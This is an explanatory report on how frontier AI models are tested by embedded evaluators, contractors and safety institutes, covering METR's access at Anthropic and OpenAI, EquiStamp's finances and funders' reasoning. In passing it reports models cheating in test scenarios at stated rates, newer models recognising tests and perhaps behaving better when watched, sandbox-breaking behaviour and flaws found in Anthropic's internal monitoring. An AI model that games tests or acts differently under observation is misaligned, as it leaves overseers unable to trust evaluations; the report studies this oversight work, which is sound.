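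Both sides connect the case to contact with outsiders. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI said that the misconduct went further than that. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether this was the real reason for dismissing them. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle either question without the company's evidence.

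The dismissals could weaken embedded evaluation even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators need employees to tell them things that aren't in the documents. Employees who saw Korbak lose his job but don't know which conversation caused it have good reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators. A week after the three researchers went public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

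KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni, one of the researchers, worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### Which arrangements are independent enough?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, supports embedded assessments that meet minimum conditions. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and receive no reward that depends on their findings. A public letter in September, signed by more than 100 AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, made similar demands and added that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators.

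| Arrangement | Editorial control | Free of other significant business | No reward tied to findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | Yes | Yes |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No, Anthropic must approve publication | Unclear | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR has | No | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI | Limited to a summary, with undisclosed redactions | Yes for METR | Yes for METR |
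| Apollo at OpenAI | Mostly, but restricted on what employees say | Yes, under Apollo's own rules | Yes, under Apollo's own rules |
| METR at OpenAI since November | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Anthropic expected it to fund the embedded work itself. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The conditions address such ties by requiring disclosure.

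Accenture fails the test because of its other business with Anthropic. Direct payment wouldn't disqualify it, because the conditions rule out only payments that depend on the findings. Anthropic's own requirements seem stricter. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. As a business partner that Anthropic pays for evaluation work, Accenture does not seem to fully meet that standard.

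### Can six people keep up?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the METR team is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with all the reading that comes with an employee's access. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but their report gives little information about the rest.

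The early exercises support both of his points. One METR researcher needed only three weeks to find several weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring. But the evaluators had to rely on AI agents to get through the Hugging Face material, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits.

Random sampling can let a small team draw conclusions about far more transcripts than it could read. If evaluators pick 300 agent transcripts at random and find no misconduct, they can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of all the transcripts contain misconduct they would have recognised. This would be reassuring about a common fault such as cheating on tests. But if the company has ten million transcripts, up to 100,000 could still contain misconduct, and a single one might be enough for a catastrophe. For rare dangers, evaluators would do better to attack the monitoring system and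 see whether it catches them.

Hiring more people will take time. Six people would have been 12 to 29 percent of METR's staff at the end of 2025, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of its size. METR now also works inside OpenAI, so each embedded team may leave fewer people to test models before release.

### Can evaluators stay critical?

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months tend to befriend them, and may start to see the company's problems as they do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests moving evaluators between companies, making them wait before they take a job at one, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

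Anthropic's secrecy rules make the last of these suggestions difficult. The six METR employees work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may also keep the evidence from the people best placed to notice a colleague becoming too lenient. Anthropic could clear one or two METR staff outside this group to read the full findings before publication.

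A company can also make embedded evaluators less effective without removing them, by answering questions slowly, approving fewer interviews or leaving them out of meetings. The right to report publicly on access limits gives evaluators some protection, because a company that restricted them after a critical report would have to explain itself. This protection works best if evaluators publish regularly, so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

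Because the arrangements are voluntary, they also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage. A company that lets evaluators in creates records that could embarrass it or end up in court. After Capital One's data breach, for instance, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A competitor that refuses to host evaluators faces less of this risk.

### The comparison with bank examiners

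Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, so examiners work inside to notice dangerous decisions in time. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

The law lets those examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners, declare some records off limits or make the examiners leave, and the regulator can order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR has only the rights in its contract with Anthropic. Krell adds that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

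METR has more freedom than bank examiners in one respect, because it can tell the public what it finds, while their reports are normally confidential. Publicity can push a company to fix a flaw in its monitoring, since the fix is inexpensive and refusing would look careless. Publicity is less likely to make a company abandon a valuable model.

Meat inspection shows what stronger rules could look like. American law forbids slaughtering animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. Under a similar rule for frontier AI, a company that removed its evaluators would have to stop training its models until the evaluators returned.

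## Which testing is left to contractors, and what does nobody cover?

Embedded evaluators work at only two companies so far and examine only part of those companies' work. Much of the safety testing of frontier models still happens in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Contractors help build tests, and some risks get little attention from anyone outside the developer.

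### Who tested the latest models?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for outside tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research ran these tests, and the institute also tested how easily people can monitor the model. Gray Swan, a commercial firm, tested the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. OpenAI published the card for the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the institute again found misaligned behaviour.

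The UK institute, METR and an organisation called Frontier Design tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 is a more restricted version for the general public.

The table combines these cards with other accounts from 2026. An outside tester may have covered only a small part of the area where it is listed.

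| Risk area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | In-house; SecureBio tested the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | In-house, with expert teams and graders; SecureBio is reviewing the August risk report | Google in-house; Meta and xAI unclear |
| Hacking | In-house; UK institute | In-house; an unnamed security firm compared bug-finding | Google in-house; Meta and xAI unclear |
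| Automated AI research | In-house; METR tested the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | In-house; METR | Unclear |
| Alignment and cheating | In-house; UK institute; Apollo | In-house; UK institute, METR and Frontier Design, division of work unclear | Gray Swan tests public Gemini and Grok models |
| Prompt injection | In-house; Gray Swan, terms unclear | In-house; Gray Swan tests public models | Gray Swan tests public Gemini models |
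| Self-harm, child safety and other everyday harms | In-house | In-house | Google in-house; Meta and xAI unclear |
| Agents used inside the company | In-house; METR, Redwood and embedded evaluators | In-house; METR | METR's early 2026 pilot covered Google and Meta, but not xAI |
| Updates after release | In-house; outside retesting unclear | In-house; outside retesting unclear | Unclear |

Companies don't always identify the outsiders they rely on. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic credited METR with tests that supported its view of the risk from automated research. Three weeks later, in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it credited only "external testing". Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm's finding that every other frontier model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found.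 Readers can't tell whether the firm was a customer, a contractor or neither.

OpenAI describes Gray Swan's work as a collaboration, which could mean a paid contract or a joint research project. The difference matters because a contractor usually needs the client's permission to publish a bad result.

Outside testing concentrates on hacking, weapons and loss of control, the risks that worry governments most. OpenAI names no outside tester in the Astra card's sections on self-harm, violence, users under 18 and harmful images, although these problems probably affect far more people than bioweapons advice does. In-house tests in such areas can contain ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. An independent rerun before release might have caught the error.

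Even when a named outside evaluator covers an area, it may not have tested the latest model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90 percent, and that it answered 99 percent of harmless prompts correctly. OpenAI says the newer model, Astra, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards much better than Sol did. SecureBio's figures can't confirm this because they cover only Sol.

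### Why evaluators use contractors

Building a test takes many more people than running it. The builders have to write the tasks, set up the computers, check the automatic scoring and find skilled people to attempt the tasks for comparison. A few people can then run the test on one model after another.

If an evaluator wants three human attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt takes eight hours, it needs 2,400 hours of skilled work. That would occupy one person for more than a year, or 15 people for a month. If the evaluator hired 15 permanent employees, it would have little for them to do after that month.

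Some tests also need rare specialists for only a few days. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, 16 participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 on one about rare earths. Most said it would have been impossible to do the task in 16 hours without the model. If participants spent the full 16 hours on each scenario they worked on, the exercise took 512 hours, or less than 13 weeks of one person's time. That is too little work for a company to employ a permanent team of phage experts.

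Independent evaluators use contractors for the same reasons. EquiStamp, the company run by Chris Canal, says it helped METR develop HCAST and RE-Bench, two sets of tasks that measure what AI agents can do. It also worked on the UK institute's testing software and on benchmarks for Redwood Research and a university laboratory. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary expertise.

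METR can use a contractor without making its evaluation any less independent of the developer, because METR still interprets the results and decides what to conclude. When a developer such as OpenAI hires the contractor, the developer interprets the results.

However, several evaluators may hire the same contractor. If EquiStamp made the same mistake in its work for METR and for the UK institute, the two evaluators' results could agree and both be wrong. Shared testing software carries a similar risk, but readers are less likely to notice this one because they may not know who built each test.

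### EquiStamp's cash problem

In 2025, EquiStamp asked for $400,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. It said it was profitable and had plenty of demand, but was turning down AI safety projects because it couldn't pay its engineers while it waited for clients to pay.

EquiStamp's projects lasted two to five months and could need dozens of engineers. Afterwards the client usually had no more work until its next round of evaluations, so EquiStamp moved the same trained people to another client. It paid them weekly, but most clients paid 30 days after being billed, and the European Commission paid every six months. By EquiStamp's own calculation, its $192,000 in working capital limited it to $192,000 of salaries a month.

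The limit is much lower when clients take longer to pay. If a client pays 180 days after the work, EquiStamp has to cover six months of salaries first, so $192,000 supports only $32,000 of salaries a month. The calculation below ignores profit and the time it takes to send a bill.

| Working capital | Monthly salaries if clients pay after 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
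| $192,000 | $192,000 | $64,000 | $32,000 |
| $592,000, with the investment | $592,000 | about $197,000 | about $99,000 |

Extra demand makes this problem worse because every new project adds salaries to pay in advance, so even a profitable firm can end up refusing work. With the $400,000, EquiStamp could pay about three times as many salaries in advance as before.

EquiStamp itself reported the shortage, in an application for funding. It doesn't say how many projects it declined, which clients they came from or whether someone else did the work. Its clients could also have eased the problem by paying a deposit or settling their bills sooner.

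One commenter on Manifund objected that the request was a business loan disguised as a grant, from a profitable company that wanted free money instead of bank financing. Canal agreed that EquiStamp needed a loan and said he would have preferred one. The US Small Business Administration had refused to back a loan to the company because new rules required entirely American ownership and his co-founder was British. He said private banks were following the same policy. The commenter apologised for misjudging his motives.

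Manifund invested in EquiStamp through a SAFE, an agreement that gives an investor shares later, typically when the company next raises money. The investment would turn into shares at a company value of at most $8 million, so EquiStamp was giving up roughly 5 percent of the company, or more if it turned out to be worth less than that.

Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund because EquiStamp had worked with the most prominent AI safety research organisations and had been profitable, and because he liked the idea of supporting for-profit companies with the right aims. The funding came through Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, a fund that will receive any proceeds and can use them for other grants. Manifund later said that it prefers to give companies investments or loans rather than grants, especially for six-figure sums, because these encourage financial discipline.

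That addresses the complaint about free money, but it doesn't explain why EquiStamp got an investment when it wanted a loan. Manifund was able to handle a loan, since Zhang arranged one for $400,000 for another organisation, Ink & Switch.

### Contract or permanent staff?

Contractors suit short bursts of building. For most other comparisons between contract and permanent teams, the evidence is thin.

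| | Contract team | Permanent team | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to start if trained people are free and the firm can pay them | Ready for routine work, but slow to expand for a big project | Mostly argued; EquiStamp's own account |
| Continuity | The people who know the code may leave when the project ends | Keeps that knowledge while staff stay | Argued |
| Knowledge of the model | Depends on what the client shares | Deep for in-house teams, patchier for independent evaluators | Some, from individual cases |
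| Upkeep of old tests | Usually needs another contract | Part of the job, but competes with new work | Good evidence that tests age quickly; who maintains them better is only argued |
| Freedom to report | The client usually decides | Varies by employer; weakest for in-house staff | Experimental, but from pollution auditing |

EquiStamp says its engineers can move between projects with almost no extra effort because they already know the most widely used testing software. This is plausible for work in that software, but it would be less true of a test that relied on one company's private systems, where an outsider might spend weeks learning what an employee already knows.

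An evaluator can sometimes get more continuity from a contractor than from recruiting its own temporary engineers for each project. The temporary engineers all leave when the project ends, while a contractor that keeps its engineers employed on other work can send some of them back a year later. Whether it does depends on its other clients and on whether it can afford to pay the engineers between projects.

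The best evidence that knowing the model helps is the monitoring flaw METR found inside Anthropic, which a newcomer would probably have missed. METR was also an outsider, so its advantage came from time and access rather than from being employed by Anthropic. A contractor with the same access could gain the same knowledge, but a two-month contract leaves little time to use it.

The weak point of buying a test as a finished product is upkeep, because new models can make the test too easy. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a typical run cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI has also dropped two of its own prompt-injection tests because recent models score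 too high for the results to be useful.

A client that buys a test this year may therefore need a harder one within months, and the people who understood the old one may have moved on. Permanent staff can see a test becoming too easy and start on its replacement, but they were no better at predicting how long Zero Energy would last. A maintenance contract could solve part of the problem if the client paid for it from the start.

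The strongest evidence is about freedom to report and comes from the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. It applies to a contractor hired by a developer to test the developer's own model, but much less to a contractor building tasks for METR, which doesn't profit if the model looks safe.

Some firms do both client work and public testing. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on prompt injection and developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia. It also publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker that ranks both companies' models (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* summarises the results). Gray Swan says it pays for these assessments itself and has the final say on their conclusions. An Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with a 94.3 percent chance of compromise across 15 attacks, so working with a company hasn't stopped Gray Swan from publishing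 a very poor score for it. An OpenAI model came first in a different test, and an outsider would have to repeat that test to rule out favouritism.

### Models that stay inside the company

Contractors can't easily check how a developer uses its own models, because this requires access to its live systems. Embedded evaluators have begun to examine this at OpenAI and Anthropic. At other developers, and between these investigations, in-house teams mostly check themselves.

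OpenAI describes strict controls on the internal use of Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and a monitoring system alerts people who can stop an agent. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet the new rules. It names no outside body in its account of these controls. The institute and Apollo tested the model's behaviour, but those tests don't show whether alerts reach someone at night and whether that person stops the agent in time.

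A model that never leaves the company may not get a system card. METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic referred to an internal model, Model 4. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. For that release, METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A reassuring result is safer to rely on when the tested version is stronger, but a customer reading about METR's tests could easily assume METR tested the product on sale.

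### Changes after the test

Models also change faster than outsiders can test them. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex users kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month. METR had published its evaluation in June, so anyone who looked up "GPT-5.6 Sol" in August would have found results for a model that ChatGPT no longer used.

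OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card on 22 September. It updated both 15 days later and published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). It updated Luna again on 29 October, according to the list of cards on its *Deployment safety* page. Both intervals are shorter than the four weeks in the European code of practice, so an evaluator that took the full four weeks would have finished each time with results for a model that OpenAI had already updated.

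A product can change even when the model doesn't. In September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and said its safeguards were just as robust. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Outsiders would have to test the filter together with both Fable and Opus 5 to know what a user can get.

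Sometimes a developer makes a fix that nobody outside the company can confirm. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that in its own campaigns with external testers, the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that the UK institute couldn't properly test that version. Although outsiders took part, OpenAI ran the campaigns, and the public had to rely on its account of the result.

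Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings should lapse automatically when those conditions change. Routine retesting would then become a large, repetitive job that could suit contractors well, provided an independent evaluator chose the tests and received the results.

### Developers that invite few outsiders

Outside testing depends on invitations, so it reaches the most cooperative companies first. This matters because cheating rates differed widely between companies' models in Gray Swan's public tests. In 25 scenarios where a model could cheat to get a high score, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Grok 4.7, from xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), cheated 50.9 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent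 of the time.

Outside scrutiny may not be what made OpenAI's and Anthropic's models more honest. Both companies had just been through embarrassing incidents and had strong reasons to train dishonest behaviour away themselves. Their newest models are also better at recognising tests, so some of the good behaviour may disappear outside a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and Help Net Security reports the same of Fable and Mythos 5.2 compared with other recent Claude models. A company that invites fewer outsiders also isn't necessarily worse at everything. Google did best in Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, where its Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3 percent chance of compromise.

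The scores still reveal a problem that outsiders could investigate further if Google and xAI let them. With only public access, Gray Swan can measure how often Grok 4.7 cheats, but it can't find out whether xAI already knew about the cheating, what xAI tried to do about it, or whether the agents xAI uses internally cheat as often.

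## How have funders and researchers judged the money and people spent?

Donors have given independent evaluators much more money since 2024. To explain their grants, they have mostly cited the harm that better testing could prevent rather than measured results from earlier grants.

METR's finances show the growth most clearly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to its tax filing. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, CNBC (2026) reports. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors have only promised the $71 million and may pay it over several years. Spread over three years, it would be about $24 million a year, less than double the 2024 figure.

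METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) reports about $38 million in funding for Canary, a project by METR and the research organisation RAND to develop evaluations that monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

| Recipient or project | Amount | Period | Kind of money |
|---|---:|---|---|
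| METR | $13.6 million | 2024 | Contributions received |
| Canary, including METR's share | About $38 million | Announced October 2024 | Philanthropic grant |
| METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Philanthropic commitments |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Each year | Taxes |
| Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator | $40 million | August 2026 | Funding round |
| Accenture's work at Anthropic | At least $1 billion from each company | Five years | Company spending |

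The British government spends roughly as much on its institute each year as METR raised in its best six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend about 14 times METR's new commitments on their joint work, so Accenture, Anthropic's business partner, may end up with far more resources than METR, which refuses developers' money.

CNBC compares the leading developers, which have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, with METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The comparison shows how unequal their overall resources are, but not the ratio of in-house to outside testers, because most of the developers' employees don't test models for danger. A proper comparison with in-house teams would need figures for how much developers spend on safety testing and how many people do it.

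### Is money or talent the limit?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He thinks evaluators need a viable business model. But Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR was short of talent rather than money. It had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barnes wanted a team many times larger and had been able to raise the money for it, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

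METR's growth supports her view. The organization had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and 30 in April 2026, according to the New York Times profile in The Indian Express. Even at the highest advertised salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, ignoring METR's other costs.

In 2025, by contrast, METR told potential donors that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. One reader replied that METR did great work but might not be the best choice for individual donors. Many grantmaking organisations can fund only, or mainly, American non-profits with 501(c)(3) legal status. Individuals who can also give to 501(c)(4) organisations, which have more freedom to lobby, may find better opportunities there because fewer large funders compete for them. This argument is stronger now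 that METR has raised so much.

Smaller organisations can still run short of money. EquiStamp turned down projects because it couldn't pay engineers while it waited for clients. An outside group with a useful tool may need only tens of thousands of dollars to finish it. Venkatasubramanian's view of the field and Barnes's view of METR can therefore both be right.

METR can also use funding to attract staff, since it competes with the developers for many of the same people. But if it hires someone who would otherwise have tested models in-house, the loss to the in-house team offsets part of METR's gain.

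### Funders' reasons and results

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on capability evaluation until April 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* begins with the growing interest in "if-then commitments", such as responsible scaling policies, which depend on accurate tests. Open Philanthropy didn't think testing was mature enough, because existing benchmarks were inadequate, researchers couldn't predict how models' abilities would develop, and outside evaluators had too little access.

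Open Philanthropy particularly wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. A low score on an easy test can help rule a danger out, but a high score may mean only that the test was easy. The funder therefore wanted very difficult tasks that closely matched what an attacker would have to do, and suggested ones that would take world-class experts days or longer.

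It could point to some results from an earlier call in November 2023. The British and American institutes had used two benchmarks from that call, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The grants had therefore produced something evaluators wanted to use, but this doesn't show that the institutes would have lacked a good test without the money, or that a score changed what either company did. LAB-Bench was also ageing quickly, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of its five categories.

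Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, made five smaller grants in the first half of 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that regulators had gained the authority to test frontier models before they had the means to do it well. Three grants, worth $763,000 in total, paid for evaluation work:

- FAR.AI received $500,000 to develop tests of manipulation for a consortium working with the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
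- Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month project on the same subject.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of results in a common format, which the American institute had already adopted.

The other two grants, worth about $400,000, went to organisations that coordinate AI policy groups or defend Britain's AI safety institutions politically. Founders Pledge feared that evaluation capacity would be useless if a government later dismantled the institutions that used it.

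The funder also reports that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The sequence makes it plausible that FAR.AI caused the change. But the funder was explaining why it chose FAR.AI, and its account doesn't establish what Google already knew. The finding also came before the $500,000 grant, so it is evidence of FAR.AI's ability rather than of what the grant achieved.

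METR's reports to its donors describe what it produced. The one for March to June 2026 lists a risk report, evaluations, software and research notes. According to the report, METR also hired people from leading PhD programmes, gave some of its best contractors permanent jobs, and recruited an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a non-profit. Donors can see from this that METR has been active, but METR doesn't estimate what developers would have done without it. Founders Pledge doesn't estimate what would have happened without its grants either.

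Praise for METR's influence has the same limitation, because policymakers can read a report without changing a policy in response. In an interview with Ajeya Cotra, the host of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' podcast called METR's research on autonomous abilities "super influential" and widely read in policy circles. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024 and has since joined METR, so the people who judge the field sometimes also work in it.

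Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public accountability as the reason for using outside evaluators. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. A funder who accepted this reason would want to know whether anyone outside the company believed the evaluators, rather than how many faults they found.

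Donors give without better evidence because even a tiny reduction in the risk of a catastrophe could justify the spending. For a hypothetical catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage, spending $71 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by about one in 140,000. Nobody could measure such a small change. The same calculation would also justify almost any project with a tiny chance of preventing a disaster, so it doesn't help a donor choose between METR, a rival evaluator and a campaign for stricter laws.

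### Has METR taken people from other useful work?

Besides money, METR uses the time of capable researchers who could be working elsewhere. In an online discussion in 2026, Barnes denied that METR had used up much of the AI safety field's experienced technical talent. She said only two or three of its current staff had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined, and that she tracked this because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

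One critic went through METR's staff list and recognised about half the names. He listed 14 people, Barnes among them, who had been involved in AI safety for years and would probably have found a related project if METR hadn't existed. For example, Cotra had been a grantmaker, and Lawrence Chan had worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center.

Barnes replied that she had meant full-time technical jobs, not general involvement in the field. By that standard, she counted Chan but few of the others. METR had hired some people straight from university or partway through a doctorate, while others had worked in policy, grantmaking or operations. More than one had personal reasons, such as health or location, that made other jobs difficult. She acknowledged that she had originally overstated her point, but maintained that METR had not greatly harmed the supply of technical safety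 researchers.

She contrasted METR with Anthropic, naming from memory 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had spent several years on technical safety at other organisations, mostly OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of them and thought there were probably about as many others she was less sure of. Another participant agreed that METR's effect on technical talent had been small and called Anthropic's "massive".

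The comparison is fair as a count of the experienced people each organisation has absorbed. It is harder to say whether the field lost them, because many of Anthropic's safety researchers still do safety research. People could see Anthropic's recruitment as a success or a loss, depending on whether they think in-house work makes models much safer or mainly helps Anthropic build and sell stronger models.

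Some critics also thought Barnes was counting the wrong people, because they considered organisers, entrepreneurs and good communicators more valuable to the field than another technical researcher. One argued that METR and Apollo had attracted more people than any other organisations except the AI companies, and that many of these people had hoped to make if-then commitments work. He thought those commitments had failed and the people were unlikely to leave. Barnes questioned the ranking because the UK institute was much larger than either organisation and Coefficient Giving probably employed more generalists than METR.

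Barnes has the stronger case on the narrow question of technical researchers, but a person's last job doesn't reliably show what they would have done next. A graduate who joins METR straight from university isn't leaving a safety job, but might otherwise have joined Apollo or a government institute. METR also hired a non-profit founder, which fits the critics' broader complaint because that person could perhaps have started another organisation. Settling the dispute would require knowing what other offers METR's staff had when they joined.

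### One researcher's choice

Several safety researchers have recently chosen METR over an in-house team. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. In *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, Rai (2026) reports that Benton feared a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that he wanted to keep people informed from outside.

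Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR at about the same time and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that he plans to study where misalignment comes from during training and whether current remedies are good enough. A developer could employ him to study the same questions and would probably give him more access to training, but he would have less freedom to say publicly that the developer's remedies didn't work.

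Barnes had made a similar choice in 2022, when she left OpenAI. She told TIME that she had been one of its most openly critical employees, that she wasn't good at office politics, and that she expected to be more effective outside. Someone who is good at persuading managers might reasonably choose to work inside a developer instead.

A researcher choosing between two jobs has more to consider than personal fit, because her choice also affects who gets the job she turns down. Suppose she has offers from an in-house team and from METR. Over three years in-house, she would find 20 serious problems, and the developer would fix ten. Over the same period at METR, she would have less access and find 12, and developers would fix four.

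That seems to favour the in-house job, but the researcher's best choice also depends on what would happen to the job she turns down. Suppose a slightly less skilled runner-up would get eight problems fixed in-house or three at METR.

| What happens to the job she turns down | Total fixed if she works in-house | Total fixed if she joins METR |
|---|---:|---:|
| The runner-up takes it only if it is the in-house job | 10 | 12 |
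| The runner-up takes it in either case | 13 | 12 |
| It stays empty in either case | 10 | 4 |

In the first case, the developer can replace her easily and METR can't, so she does more good at METR even though she would get fewer problems fixed there. In the second, both employers can find someone, so she should go where her extra skill matters most. In the third, her departure would leave a serious gap in the in-house team that METR could not make up for.

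Barnes's complaint about the talent shortage suggests that the first case is the most realistic, at least for an unusually skilled researcher. A few months earlier, METR had credited "strong interest from candidates" for its recent hiring in its donor report, but many of those candidates may not have been suitable. The third case is more likely for someone with rare knowledge, such as the only person who understands part of a company's monitoring system.

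The table counts only fixed problems, so it leaves out the benefit that mattered most to Benton, which is that a warning a developer ignores may still inform voters, legislators or other companies. It also leaves out benefits that an in-house researcher might bring without finding a problem, such as designing a safer training method. An experienced employee who leaves a developer for an evaluator such as METR takes knowledge of how the developer works, which the evaluator may find useful and the developer may need months to replace.

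### Alfour's case for moving the money

Alfour objects that evaluations are of little use without laws to back them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators rely on other people to win those laws while drawing money and staff away from the effort. Alfour would rather fund campaigns like ControlAI's, which teach lawmakers about the risk of extinction and press for a ban on superintelligence.

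His second argument is about the burden of proof. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when it could happen and how to prevent it. Alfour thinks a company that wants to continue under these conditions should have to prove its research won't kill everyone. He says evaluators instead let the company continue until someone outside it shows that a particular model is dangerous. He points out that the UK institute says its tests are not comprehensive and don't certify any system as safe.

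This criticism applies more to capability tests than to the reviews METR now does. Anthropic has to argue in its risk reports that the danger is low, and METR looks for flaws in the argument. That moves some of the burden back to the company. But METR can't reject a report the way a regulator can reject an application, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on sale after METR's critical review in May 2026.

Readers of the essay gave several reasons for building up evaluators before any law requires independent testing. One was that such a law is easier to pass when organisations already know how to do the testing. One reader compared this to American drug regulation. Since 1962, manufacturers have had to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but Congress imposed this duty after a public outcry and could build on institutions that earlier laws had created.

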